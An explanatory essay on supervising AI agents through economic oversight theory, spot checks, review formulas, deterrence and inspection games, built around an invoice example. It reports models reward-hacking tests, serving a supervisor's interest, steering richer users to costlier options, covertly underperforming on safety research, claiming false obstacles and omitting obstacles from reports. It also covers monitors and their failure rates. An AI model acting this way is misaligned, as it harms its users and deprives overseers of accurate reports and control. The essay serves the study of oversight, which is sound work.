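# Overseeing autonomous agents: what can replace close monitoring

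## Delegation, hidden action and trust

Delegation means giving someone else a task and some freedom to decide how to do it. In economics, the principal is the person or organization that delegates the task and bears the result, and the agent is whoever carries it out. For example, shareholders delegate to their company's managers, and a homeowner delegates to a builder. Increasingly, the agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that plans its own steps, uses software tools and acts without asking permission each time.

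Every principal has to decide how closely to watch an agent. Close monitoring, which means watching or approving most of an agent's actions as the work happens, is often a poor choice because it uses up the time that delegation was meant to save. Instead, a principal can use older alternatives, such as checking a sample of the work, giving the agent a stake in the result, relying on reputation, having agents check one another, choosing agents of good character, or limiting what any agent is able to do. Economists, management researchers and students of self-governing communities have learned a good deal about when these methods succeed with people, but it is less settled how much of this carries over to AI agents.

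Suppose a company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a day and gives them to a group of AI agents, each of which can approve payment. An agent should match every invoice to a purchase order and a delivery record, pay those that match and hold the rest. It could make a mistake, such as reading $1,200 as $12,000 or paying a bill twice. It could also cut corners by approving an invoice without opening the delivery record. Or agents could collude, if the one assigned to question another's approvals lets them all through. The bank statement would not show which of these caused a wrong payment.

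### Why delegation needs supervision

In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that the directors of joint-stock companies, who managed other people's money, would not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with that passage and gave later work much of its vocabulary. Jensen and Meckling define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principals) engage another (the agent) to perform a service for them and delegate some decision-making authority to the agent. If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. They found this problem in universities, cooperatives, unions and government offices, and at every level of management inside a firm.

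A principal-agent problem arises only when the agent knows things that the principal does not and also wants, or at least tends towards, something else. As Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, an agent with private knowledge and the same aims simply reports what it knows. Economists divide the knowledge gap into hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information concerns what the agent is like before the principal engages it, and leads to adverse selection. Hidden action is what the agent does afterwards that the principal cannot directly observe, and the resulting problem is called moral hazard.

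Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a gold mine. If the miner works hard, the mine yields $2,000 two times in three and $500 otherwise. If the miner slacks, the odds reverse. The owner sees the gold and never the digging, and a poor yield proves nothing, since a hard worker also has one a third of the time. On a flat wage the miner gains nothing from effort and makes none, so the mine yields $1,000 on average where it could have yielded $1,500. A $100 bonus for each large find is enough, in this example, to change the miner's mind, and it leaves the owner with about $1,433. (If a bonus exceeds what the agent would have accepted for the same work in plain view, economists call the excess an agency rent.)

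Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why all of this applies even to software, which can log everything it does. A language model works within a context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, so what one agent has read stays private unless the agent passes it on. Its behaviour comes from numerical parameters that are very hard to interpret. The reasoning it writes out may be hidden from the principal, or may not reflect what produced the answer. Logs help, but someone has to read them, and delegating is pointless if that takes longer than doing the task.

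That last argument is strong for human readers but weaker when a second AI system does the reading, because the expense is then computing power. OpenAI estimated in 2026 that its monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covered. A company could well decide to pay that, but it would then have a monitoring system whose work is just as hard to observe as the agent's.

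### Agency cost

Jensen and Meckling add up what delegation costs under three heads:

1. what the principal spends on monitoring;
2. what the agent spends on bonding, meaning guarantees that it will not harm the principal or will compensate the principal if it does;
3. the residual loss, which is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones.

The sum of these three costs is the agency cost. A principal usually can't reduce it to zero, and one who tries to eliminate the losses that remain will overspend on monitoring. Suppose that rechecking all 1,000 invoices costs the company $2,000 a day in clerks' time and misses $100 of bad payments, while rechecking only 100 costs $200 a day and misses $900. The lighter checking loses nine times as much to bad payments, but its total cost is $1,100 a day instead of $2,100. Rechecking every invoice becomes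 the cheaper choice if a single bad payment can run to millions.

In a footnote, Jensen and Meckling extend "monitoring" to budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules, so the term also covers several of the substitutes for close watching. The residual loss has to be measured too, and the number of finished tasks is a bad measure. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that act on their own initiative, measures the loss against the agent's mandate instead of against task success alone. For example, an invoice agent that clears its whole queue has succeeded at the task, but it may have done badly if its mandate was to pay only for goods that arrived.

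### Before, during and after

A supervisor can step in before, during or after an agent's work. Before the agent acts, the supervisor can approve the action, for example by releasing a payment the agent has prepared. During the work, the supervisor can follow the agent's steps and stop it if necessary. Afterwards, the supervisor can inspect the work. Inspecting only a chosen or random share of it is called a spot check.

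Requiring approval can prevent a bad payment, but it delays the good ones. Inspection after payment causes no delay, but it can only help recover the money and influence later payments. This limitation matters less when the principal can undo the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts drafting an email, which can be discarded, with sending one or executing a trade, and calls for stricter controls on actions that are hard to reverse. Invoice payments fall in between, because an honest supplier will refund an overpayment but a fraudulent one will have closed the account.

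Human organisations have long combined approving decisions in advance with monitoring how they are carried out. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that large corporations, partnerships and nonprofits all separate the right to initiate and carry out a decision from the right to approve and monitor it. In an accounts department, for example, the clerk who enters an invoice needs someone else to release the payment.

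When AI agents work fast, oversight during the work is the hardest to sustain. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If she reviews each message, she is handling her own correspondence again, but if she reviews only overall patterns, she will notice a breach of confidence after the damage is done. They conclude that most of the supervisor's effort should move to before the work starts, when she sets rules and states which cases the agent must refer to her, and after it ends, when she reads the record and revises the rules. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated machinery into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning, and on Peter Drucker's advice that managers set goals beforehand and assess results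 afterwards.

The argument is convincing for work made up of many small actions, but less so where a few large ones account for most of the risk. The company can have a person approve every invoice above $50,000 and leave the other 980 or so to the agents.

### Trust and reliance

A principal must in some sense trust an agent with whatever it does not watch. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Because trust is a willingness, a company can trust an agent before it has risked anything. Trust also requires vulnerability, so you can work with a colleague without trusting them if a powerful manager will punish them for cheating you.

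Mayer and colleagues argue that trust rests on the belief that the other party has the ability to do the job, benevolence towards the truster, and integrity, meaning adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. Someone can have one of these qualities without the others. An accountant may be skilled but dishonest, or devoted to a client but incompetent. Predictability alone is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everyone can predict what this boss will do, so nobody volunteers bad news.

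Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition of trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. This excludes a pocket calculator but can include AI agents, without settling whether they have a will. A more practical test here is whether a system's faults depend on who is watching, who gains or how someone has described the task. A calculator's faults do not, so mere reliance on it is reasonable. Where a system's faults do depend on such things, its past performance under observation is weaker evidence of how it will perform unobserved, and the principal has a problem of trust much like the one it has with people.

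### What self-interest can mean for an AI agent

Because an AI agent that processes invoices has no need for money or leisure, Baum and colleagues do not adopt the economists' assumption that an agent has interests of its own. They refer instead to dispositions, inherited or developed, that diverge from what the principal has laid down. Rauba and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that the self-interested agent of economic theory may fit AI agents better than it fits people, because developers train AI agents to optimise an objective. The dispute matters because a reward or a penalty can only work on an agent that responds to it. Distinguishing three possible meanings of "self-interest" resolves part of the disagreement.

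**Pursuing a score.** Training or instructions give the agent a measure of success, and the agent pursues the measure at the expense of the purpose behind it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The only way to pass was a trick that the instructions forbade, and 7% of the agents working alone used it. When the instructions included one added sentence, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. These agents all ran on one OpenAI model, and models differ a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a teammate's successful cheat. For the company,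 the equivalent sentence might be "we count an invoice as done when its status is approved".

**Serving another principal.** An agent may work faithfully for the wrong party. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight leading models recommended investments to a fictional company. Their advice leaned towards their supervisor's personal interest at the company's expense, though nobody had told them to favour it. The other party may also be outside the company. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that a vendor negotiating with a company's agent can try to win concessions by flattering it, pressing it or inventing a deadline. An assistant's maker could also have it favour an advertiser over the user without the user's knowledge, and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that the assistant disclose this conflict. Economists use the term common agency when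 several principals compete for one agent. An invoice agent won over by a supplier is in a similar position, except that the company does not know the supplier is competing for the agent.

**Having dispositions that differ from the instructions.** An agent can depart from its instructions even when it has no score to maximise and no rival to beat. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had 13 AI models choose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes for invented users who made identical requests. Eight of the models steered wealthier users to more expensive options; with Claude Opus 4.8, the gap for flights was $198. Some models did this even when the user had asked for the cheapest option, which is hard to defend, although the steering might otherwise be defended as sensible personal service. The researchers measured only the models' inputs and outputs and did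 not assume that the models have intentions.

OpenAI reported a more troubling case in November 2026. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's findings at length. Staff had noticed that when they used the GPT-6 Astra model for AI safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy. Its simplest explanation was that the model was too cautious, and held back without refusing because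 it had ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI also found that one of the automated graders used in training had, in certain tests, given higher scores to quietly withholding effort than to either openly refusing or making a full effort, though it could not show that this grader was the cause. Training a model on scores may therefore produce a lasting disposition to behave in the ways that score well.

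### Telling error from misconduct

These all differ from honest error, in which an agent tries to do what the principal asked and gets it wrong. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, error is a failure of ability, while misconduct is a failure of benevolence or integrity, in which the agent serves some other end or breaks a rule it could have followed. When judging people, courts and employers look for intent. In AI agents, intent is hard to establish and may not exist, so researchers look at the pattern of faults instead.

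The experiments on supervisors, travellers and safety research all held the task fixed and changed something that should have made no difference, such as the supervisor's bonus, the user's wealth or the label on the research. We would not expect honest errors to vary with such a change. The company can run a similar test by submitting the same invoices under different supplier names, or with and without a note that an auditor will review the batch, and checking whether the rate of wrong approvals changes. However, an innocent fault can also affect one group more than another. For example, an agent that misreads European decimal commas will consistently overpay European suppliers even though it isn't trying to favour them. A change in the error rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that the errors are dishonest.

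How an agent reports its work is further evidence. If an agent pays the wrong amount but flags its doubt, the company can correct the mistake, whereas leaving the doubt out of its summary turns the mistake into a hidden action. Recent models have not been dependable in their reporting. OpenAI dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less reliable in explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026). OpenAI did release the GPT-6.2 models, although its safety documentation records that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, as thezvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A company that judges its invoice agents by their own summaries would miss such omissions, so it has to check some of the files itself.

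## How much human supervisors can check

How many of its agents' files a company needs to check depends on how often the agents are right, how many of their errors the checkers notice, and what standard the company wants to meet.

### The share of work to review

Let *a* be the agent's raw accuracy, meaning the share of its work that is right before anyone corrects it. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers notice and fix in the files they look at, and let *r* be the share of files they look at. If the company picks files at random, reviewers see a share *r* of the errors and fix a share *c* of those, so the accuracy of the finished work is

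a + (1 − a) × c × r

Setting this equal to a target accuracy *t* and solving for *r* gives the share of work to review:

r = (t − a) / ((1 − a) × c)

In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) derives the same threshold within a mathematical theory of supervising AI systems. In one example, an agent is right 55% of the time and a reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the output they review. To deliver 80% accuracy, the reviewer must review 85% of the output.

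Suppose the invoice agents handle 95% of invoices correctly, which leaves 50 errors in 1,000, and the clerks catch 70% of the errors they see. A target of 98% means fixing 30 of the 50. To fix 30, the clerks have to see about 43 errors, which means opening about 857 invoices. At four minutes each, that is 57 hours of work a day, or seven full-time clerks. The clerks can't reach a target of 99% by reviewing more, because it requires fixing 40 errors and they would fix only 35 even if they opened every invoice.

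| Raw accuracy | Catch rate | Target | Reviews needed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 98% | 857 |
| 95% | 90% | 98% | 667 |
| 97% | 70% | 98% | 476 |
| 95% | 70% | 99% | impossible |
| 95% | 90% | 99% | 889 |
| 97% | 70% | 99% | 952 |

The company can review far fewer invoices if it knows where the errors are likely to be. Suppose 200 of the invoices come from new suppliers and contain 40 of the 50 errors. Clerks who check those 200 first will fix 28 errors, and will then have to check only about 229 of the remaining 800 invoices to find the last two they need. This reduces the total from 857 reviews to 429. But clerks who miss three errors in ten still cannot reach 99% accuracy, whichever invoices the company selects.

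### Masking

Correcting agents' errors makes the agents look more competent than they are, an effect Azevedo calls masking. After the clerks have reviewed 857 invoices, the company's records show 980 correct payments, although the agents got only 950 right. A manager who sees 98% on a dashboard may well conclude that the agents need less checking and cut the reviews to 100 a day, which lowers accuracy to about 95.4%.

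Masking also hides declines in the agents' accuracy. If the agents slip from 95% to 93% and the clerks keep catching the same share of errors, the accuracy of the finished work falls only from 98% to 97.2%. Azevedo measures masking as the ratio of corrected to raw accuracy. If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, the corrected work is 90% accurate, which makes the agent appear 35% more accurate than it is. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy that based an agent's authority on its corrected results granted it 36% too much authority.

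As Azevedo points out, masking differs from ordinary hidden action because the principal's own reviewer causes it, so changing the agent's rewards would not fix it. It helps to keep one record of what the agent submitted and another of what finally went out. The record of submissions can still overstate the agents' accuracy, because clerks miss some errors. Clerks who check 100 random invoices will find three or four of the five errors in them, so the agents will seem about 96.5% accurate. To correct for this, the company needs to know what share of errors its clerks catch, which it can estimate by slipping invoices with known errors into their queue.

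### Azevedo's allocation rule

A company with several kinds of work must also decide how much of each to hand over. Azevedo treats this as a problem of minimising the cost of oversight while still delivering a required amount of correct work. The cost rises with the square of the workload delegated in each category, so piling everything into one category is expensive. In the solution, each category's share of the delegated workload is proportional to

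a × √(a × (1 − a))

up to a ceiling that depends on how far the principal trusts the agent there. The expression is largest at a = 0.75, so supervised delegation should concentrate where the agent is right about three times in four. Azevedo's reasoning is that review seldom finds anything when the agent is nearly always right, and that it has diminishing returns when most of the output needs redoing.

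Applied literally, the rule would give a category in which the agent is 99% accurate less than a third of the workload of one in which it is 75% accurate. This is odd, because a company that simply wants correct payments would hand over the 99% category first. The result arises because Azevedo weights costs with a measure from information geometry that treats oversight as very expensive where the agent is nearly perfect. The simpler formula is a better guide for placing reviewers. Each check prevents (1 − a) × c errors on average, so the clerks should begin where errors are most frequent or where a single error costs the most.

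Azevedo's estimate of how long a system can run before somebody has to step in looks more useful. Azevedo subtracts the target accuracy and an allowance for the workflow's complexity from the best accuracy the system can reach, then divides the result by the rate at which accuracy is declining. In Azevedo's example, a reconstructed software-delivery workflow of 2,400 items, the best accuracy was 0.86, the target 0.75 and the allowance 0.046, which left a margin of 0.064. With accuracy falling by 0.012 per period, the margin would last about five periods.

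That workflow is the closest the paper comes to field evidence. Everything else comes from simulations that share the theory's assumptions, so their agreement with the theory mostly confirms the algebra. The theory also makes the strong assumptions that every output is simply right or wrong, that errors at different stages are independent, that the reviewer's catch rate never changes, and that agents do not adapt to the reviewer. Azevedo acknowledges these limits and presents the theory as a base case. The assumption of a constant catch rate matters most here, because there is now direct evidence against it.

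### Span of control and fan-out

One person can supervise only a limited number of others. Managers use the term "span of control" for the number of subordinates a person directly supervises. Researchers who study how people operate robots have a formula for a similar quantity, "fan-out", which is the number of robots one person can operate at once.

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build the formula from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator has turned away. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it once (they prefer the term "interaction effort", because much of the work happens in the operator's head). Then

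fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

Suppose an invoice agent can work alone for 18 minutes (its neglect time) before it needs a clerk, who then takes two minutes to sort out its problem. One clerk can then run (2 + 18) / 2 = 10 agents. A car has almost no neglect time, so one person can drive only one.

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, restated this as activity time divided by interaction time, where

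activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

Overlap is the share of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. A car keeps moving while the driver steers, so its overlap is 1 and the two formulas give the same result. A factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up, so its overlap is 0. If the invoice agents stop work while the clerk deals with them, fan-out falls from ten to nine.

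In practice the number is lower, because interaction time grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two steps take longer with more robots. If a clerk with ten agents needs three minutes for each problem instead of two, fan-out drops to seven. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010) of several operators supervising robots together also suggested that operators may be more effective when they work below full capacity.

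Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it by putting simulated robots in random places and timing how long they ran before getting stuck. The results did not fit the formula. Videotapes showed that people saw dead ends coming and redirected the robots early, and gave them short, safe goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. A robot that could have worked alone for ten minutes might need the operator's attention for a new command after three or four. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to measuring how long robots stayed active between commands.

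Olsen and Goodrich add that designers can raise neglect time without saving any effort. Slowing a robot down raises it, for example, because the robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle. A robot that accepts elaborate logical instructions may run for hours, but writing the instructions can take up all the time saved. Likewise, an AI agent that works alone for an afternoon may save its user no time if the brief took all morning to write.

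The formula has a more serious weakness for AI agents, which can make mistakes without stopping. The robots in Olsen and Wood's experiments stopped when they hit an obstacle, so an operator could see which ones needed help. An invoice agent that starts misreading a currency keeps approving payments at full speed. Fan-out therefore estimates how many agents a clerk can keep busy, which may be far more than the number whose work the clerk can check. A clerk running ten agents that together process 1,000 invoices a day might have time to open only about 120 of the files.

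### What users of AI agents do

The best data on how people supervise AI agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked for permission before each such action by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

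Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't paying attention. To test whether they were, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through the session, each tester got a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated check, in which a second AI model judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

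Anthropic was about to make that automated check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were also working in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose, which may explain why so few of them caught the command. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Putting these numbers into the review formula gives much lower accuracy. If the clerks caught 13.6% of errors instead of 70%, opening all 1,000 invoices would raise accuracy from 95% to only 95.7%. Milder fatigue would also put the 98% target out of reach. Suppose the clerks catch 70% of the errors in the first 400 invoices of the day and 30% after that. Reviewing 857 invoices then yields about 97.1% accuracy instead of 98%, and reviewing all 1,000 yields only 97.3%.

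Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste more than danger. Still, a plan is a better thing to ask about, because users can judge the whole task in terms they understand while it is still easy to change course. Baum and colleagues similarly advise shifting the supervisor's effort to before the work begins.

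Many users turn the requests off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Requiring a person to approve every action can therefore result in no human approval at all. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That caution is justified, because the check missed 17% of cases in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

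Supervision also changes as people gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

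Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and if it is right, a rise in automatic approval doesn't mean that users are neglecting supervision. But experienced users may also be taking on harder tasks, which need more correction however they are supervised. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start. The data can't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

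Complex tasks get less human supervision per step than simple ones. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

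### What a reviewer can see

Even a fully alert reviewer misses errors that don't show in the material under review. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe how this happens. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can do ordinary research tasks, and interviewed people who build, use and study agents.

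In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent passed because its figures fell within the permitted margin, but the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent had used a single fly to stand in for all of them, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed. The researchers found this out only when they went through the record of the agent's work.

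A reviewer who looks only at results cannot catch an agent that skips a check but still gets the right result. For example, an invoice agent that approves a payment without opening the delivery record will usually be right, because most goods do arrive. A reviewer who looks only at the payment will count it as a success, which raises the agent's measured accuracy and strengthens the case for fewer checks.

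The record of an agent's work may be very long, which makes it hard for a supervisor to check. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on the question of which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it takes about half an hour, and a person could perhaps have answered the question in that time. Passi and Singh also warn against relying on the agent's own summary instead.

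They argue that a person overseeing an agent needs to know what it can and can't do, see what it is doing, control it and intervene in time, whether the oversight comes before, during or after the work. They think developers mostly supply the means of intervention, such as pause buttons and confirmation prompts, and neglect to help people understand and observe the agent well enough to tell when to intervene.

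The laboratory also offers a more hopeful example, from a task about how flies walk. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over a couple of seconds. One line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. The plot takes only a moment to check, and it tests the method as well as the result. It can still look fine when the labels are wrong, because some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes them up can attach every label to the wrong video frame. Even so, a few well-chosen checks of this sort are probably more useful than a complete log. For invoices, the equivalent might be a screen that shows the order, the delivery record and the payment side by side, and marks any document the agent never opened.

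Guiding an agent in advance also has drawbacks. The researchers argued over how much of the method to write into an agent's instructions. Short instructions left the agent to guess, while writing long ones meant doing much of its thinking for it. Passi and Singh conclude that the organisations that build and deploy agents should share the burden. They want builders to let users trace each part of a result to the steps behind it, and deployers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Without these measures, the user is mainly there to take the blame. Their evidence comes largely from one laboratory, so it explains how oversight breaks down but doesn't show how often.

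### Agents that ask for help

When people can check only a small part of an agent's work, it would help if the agent could tell them which part to check. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study how an agent might learn to do this. At each step, a fixed AI system proposes an action. A control layer on the agent's side chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

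In the main version, both players receive the same score. They lose a large amount for an unsafe action and a small amount each time the agent asks or the human oversees. In one experiment, the penalties were 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always prevents the harm, asking improves the expected score for a single step whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.2 / 50, or 0.4%. An invoice agent scored this way would refer any payment with more than a 1-in-250 chance of being seriously wrong and make the other payments without asking.

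Overman and Bayati also prove a more general result. Suppose that each player's expected total score splits into two parts:

agent's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the human's behaviour

human's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the agent's behaviour

If the agent gains by switching from asking to acting alone, the part of its value that it shares with the human must have risen, because nothing else in the agent's value has changed. The human gains the same amount from that shared part. The rest of the human's value could still fall, so Overman and Bayati assume that it doesn't, meaning that people don't benefit merely from being asked. Under these conditions, the agent never gains from acting alone at the human's expense.

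The researchers tested the idea in two settings. In a simple grid world, a robot trained on safe ground had to cross a map with lava added. The simulated human knew only how to avoid the lava and picked among the safe moves at random. After training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the robot asked and the human oversaw about 28% of the time. The second setting used 144 office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange, with no mention of what to buy. The trained agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones.

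That is the selectivity an overloaded supervisor needs, but the "human" in the second experiment was another language model, trained alongside the agent. It didn't tire, and the rules of the experiment guaranteed a safe next step whenever it answered a request. The researchers had also labelled the risky steps in advance, so the agent could learn from a reliable penalty. A company would need reviewers to find out which payments were wrong before it could train an agent on them.

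A common score also removes the conflict of interest that makes delegation difficult. Overman and Bayati do allow for private interests and show that the harm to the human then stays within a limit, but the limit is loose. If each player's private interest is worth at most 0.1 per step and the players value each step at 99% of the one before, the human could lose up to 40 points, nearly the penalty for walking into the lava once.

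*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a later version of the game in which the agent and the human each know something the other does not. When the agent's request for help is a credible signal, the human can use it to revise her view of the situation before deciding what to correct. The agent learns what she knows mainly from the corrections that follow its requests, so an agent that rarely asks is unlikely to find out that it should ask more.

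Agents already ask for human input in some cases. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Overman and Bayati designed their game for cooperative agents that might go wrong by accident, and they deliberately gave the human no way to overrule an agent that doesn't ask. But GPT-6 Astra held back effort on safety research without saying so. The company therefore can't rely only on agents to ask, and also has to open some files that no agent has referred to it.

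## Random checks and penalties

Checks can deter misconduct as well as find errors to repair. An agent that will be penalized if a clerk finds misconduct has a reason to behave on every invoice, including those that nobody checks. A company that wants only deterrence can check far fewer invoices than one that also wants to repair errors, provided that its agents respond to penalties and can't tell which invoices will be checked.

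### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the modern version of this idea in a 1968 essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker assumes that a person commits an offence when it offers more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

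Let *g* be what an agent gains from a breach, *p* the detection probability and *S* the sanction, meaning what the agent loses when the company finds the breach. If the agent keeps the gain either way and cares only about the average result, it complies when

p × S ≥ g

Suppose that approving an invoice without opening the delivery record saves an agent effort worth 5, and that the agent loses 100 if the company finds out. The units could be dollars for a human, or points for an AI agent that pursues a score. To deter the agent, the chance of detection has to be at least 5 / 100, or 5%, so the clerks need to check 50 of the day's 1,000 invoices. They had to open 857 to raise accuracy from 95% to 98% by correcting honest errors.

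The numbers differ so much because clerks can correct only the files they open, while the threat of a penalty can deter cheating in all 1,000. But the threat doesn't prevent honest errors, such as misreading $1,200 as $12,000, because the agent doesn't choose to make them. In 50 random files, the clerks would find only two or three such mistakes. The company therefore needs to know whether it is dealing with cheating or honest errors before it decides how much to check.

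The 5% figure also depends on clerks noticing every breach in the files they open. If they notice 70% of breaches, they have to check about 7% of invoices. If they notice only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, they have to check 37%. Penalising honest agents by mistake also weakens deterrence, because it makes honesty less rewarding. If clerks notice every breach but wrongly penalise the agent for one in ten of the honest files they open, they have to check 5.6% of invoices instead of 5%.

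The penalty must also grow with the number of breaches. An agent that skips all 1,000 delivery records gains 5,000. If the company finds 50 breaches and charges 100 for each, the agent breaks even. If the company charges 100 in total, however many breaches it finds, the agent keeps 4,900.

If an agent is indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size. Checking 5% of files with a penalty of 100 therefore deters as much as checking 1% with a penalty of 500. Since checks cost money and a larger fine costs almost nothing extra, the cheapest policy seems to be very rare checks with very large penalties. Becker notes that English-speaking countries tended towards this policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, catching few offenders but punishing them severely.

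Yet Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Early studies of seven serious crimes across US states usually pointed the same way. In Becker's model, this means that offenders like risk, so a company that relies on rare checks and huge penalties may deter less than it calculates. The best policy in his model minimises the sum of the harm from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them, rather than eliminating offences altogether. This sum is much like Jensen and Meckling's agency cost.

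### The inspection game

The deterrence condition assumes that the company can set the detection probability, but someone has to do the checking and may prefer not to. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the field to the arms control problems of the 1960s and describe later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

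A simple version comes from Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. The checker pays a cost *k* for each check and receives a reward *R* for each breach found. Suppose that opening a file costs a clerk 4 in time and effort, and finding a breach earns the clerk 40. With the same gain and sanction as before, the results for each file are:

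| | Clerk checks | Clerk doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cheats | agent −95, clerk +36 | agent +5, clerk 0 |
| Agent complies | agent 0, clerk −4 | agent 0, clerk 0 |

None of the four combinations is stable. If agents always cheat, the clerk wants to check everything. If the clerk checks everything, the agents want to comply. Once they comply, checking costs 4 and finds nothing, so the clerk stops, and then cheating pays again. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides act at random, each with a frequency that leaves the other with no reason to change:

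1. If agents cheat on a share *q* of files, a check earns the clerk q × R − k on average. The clerk is indifferent between checking and not checking when this is zero, so q = k / R = 4 / 40 = 10%.
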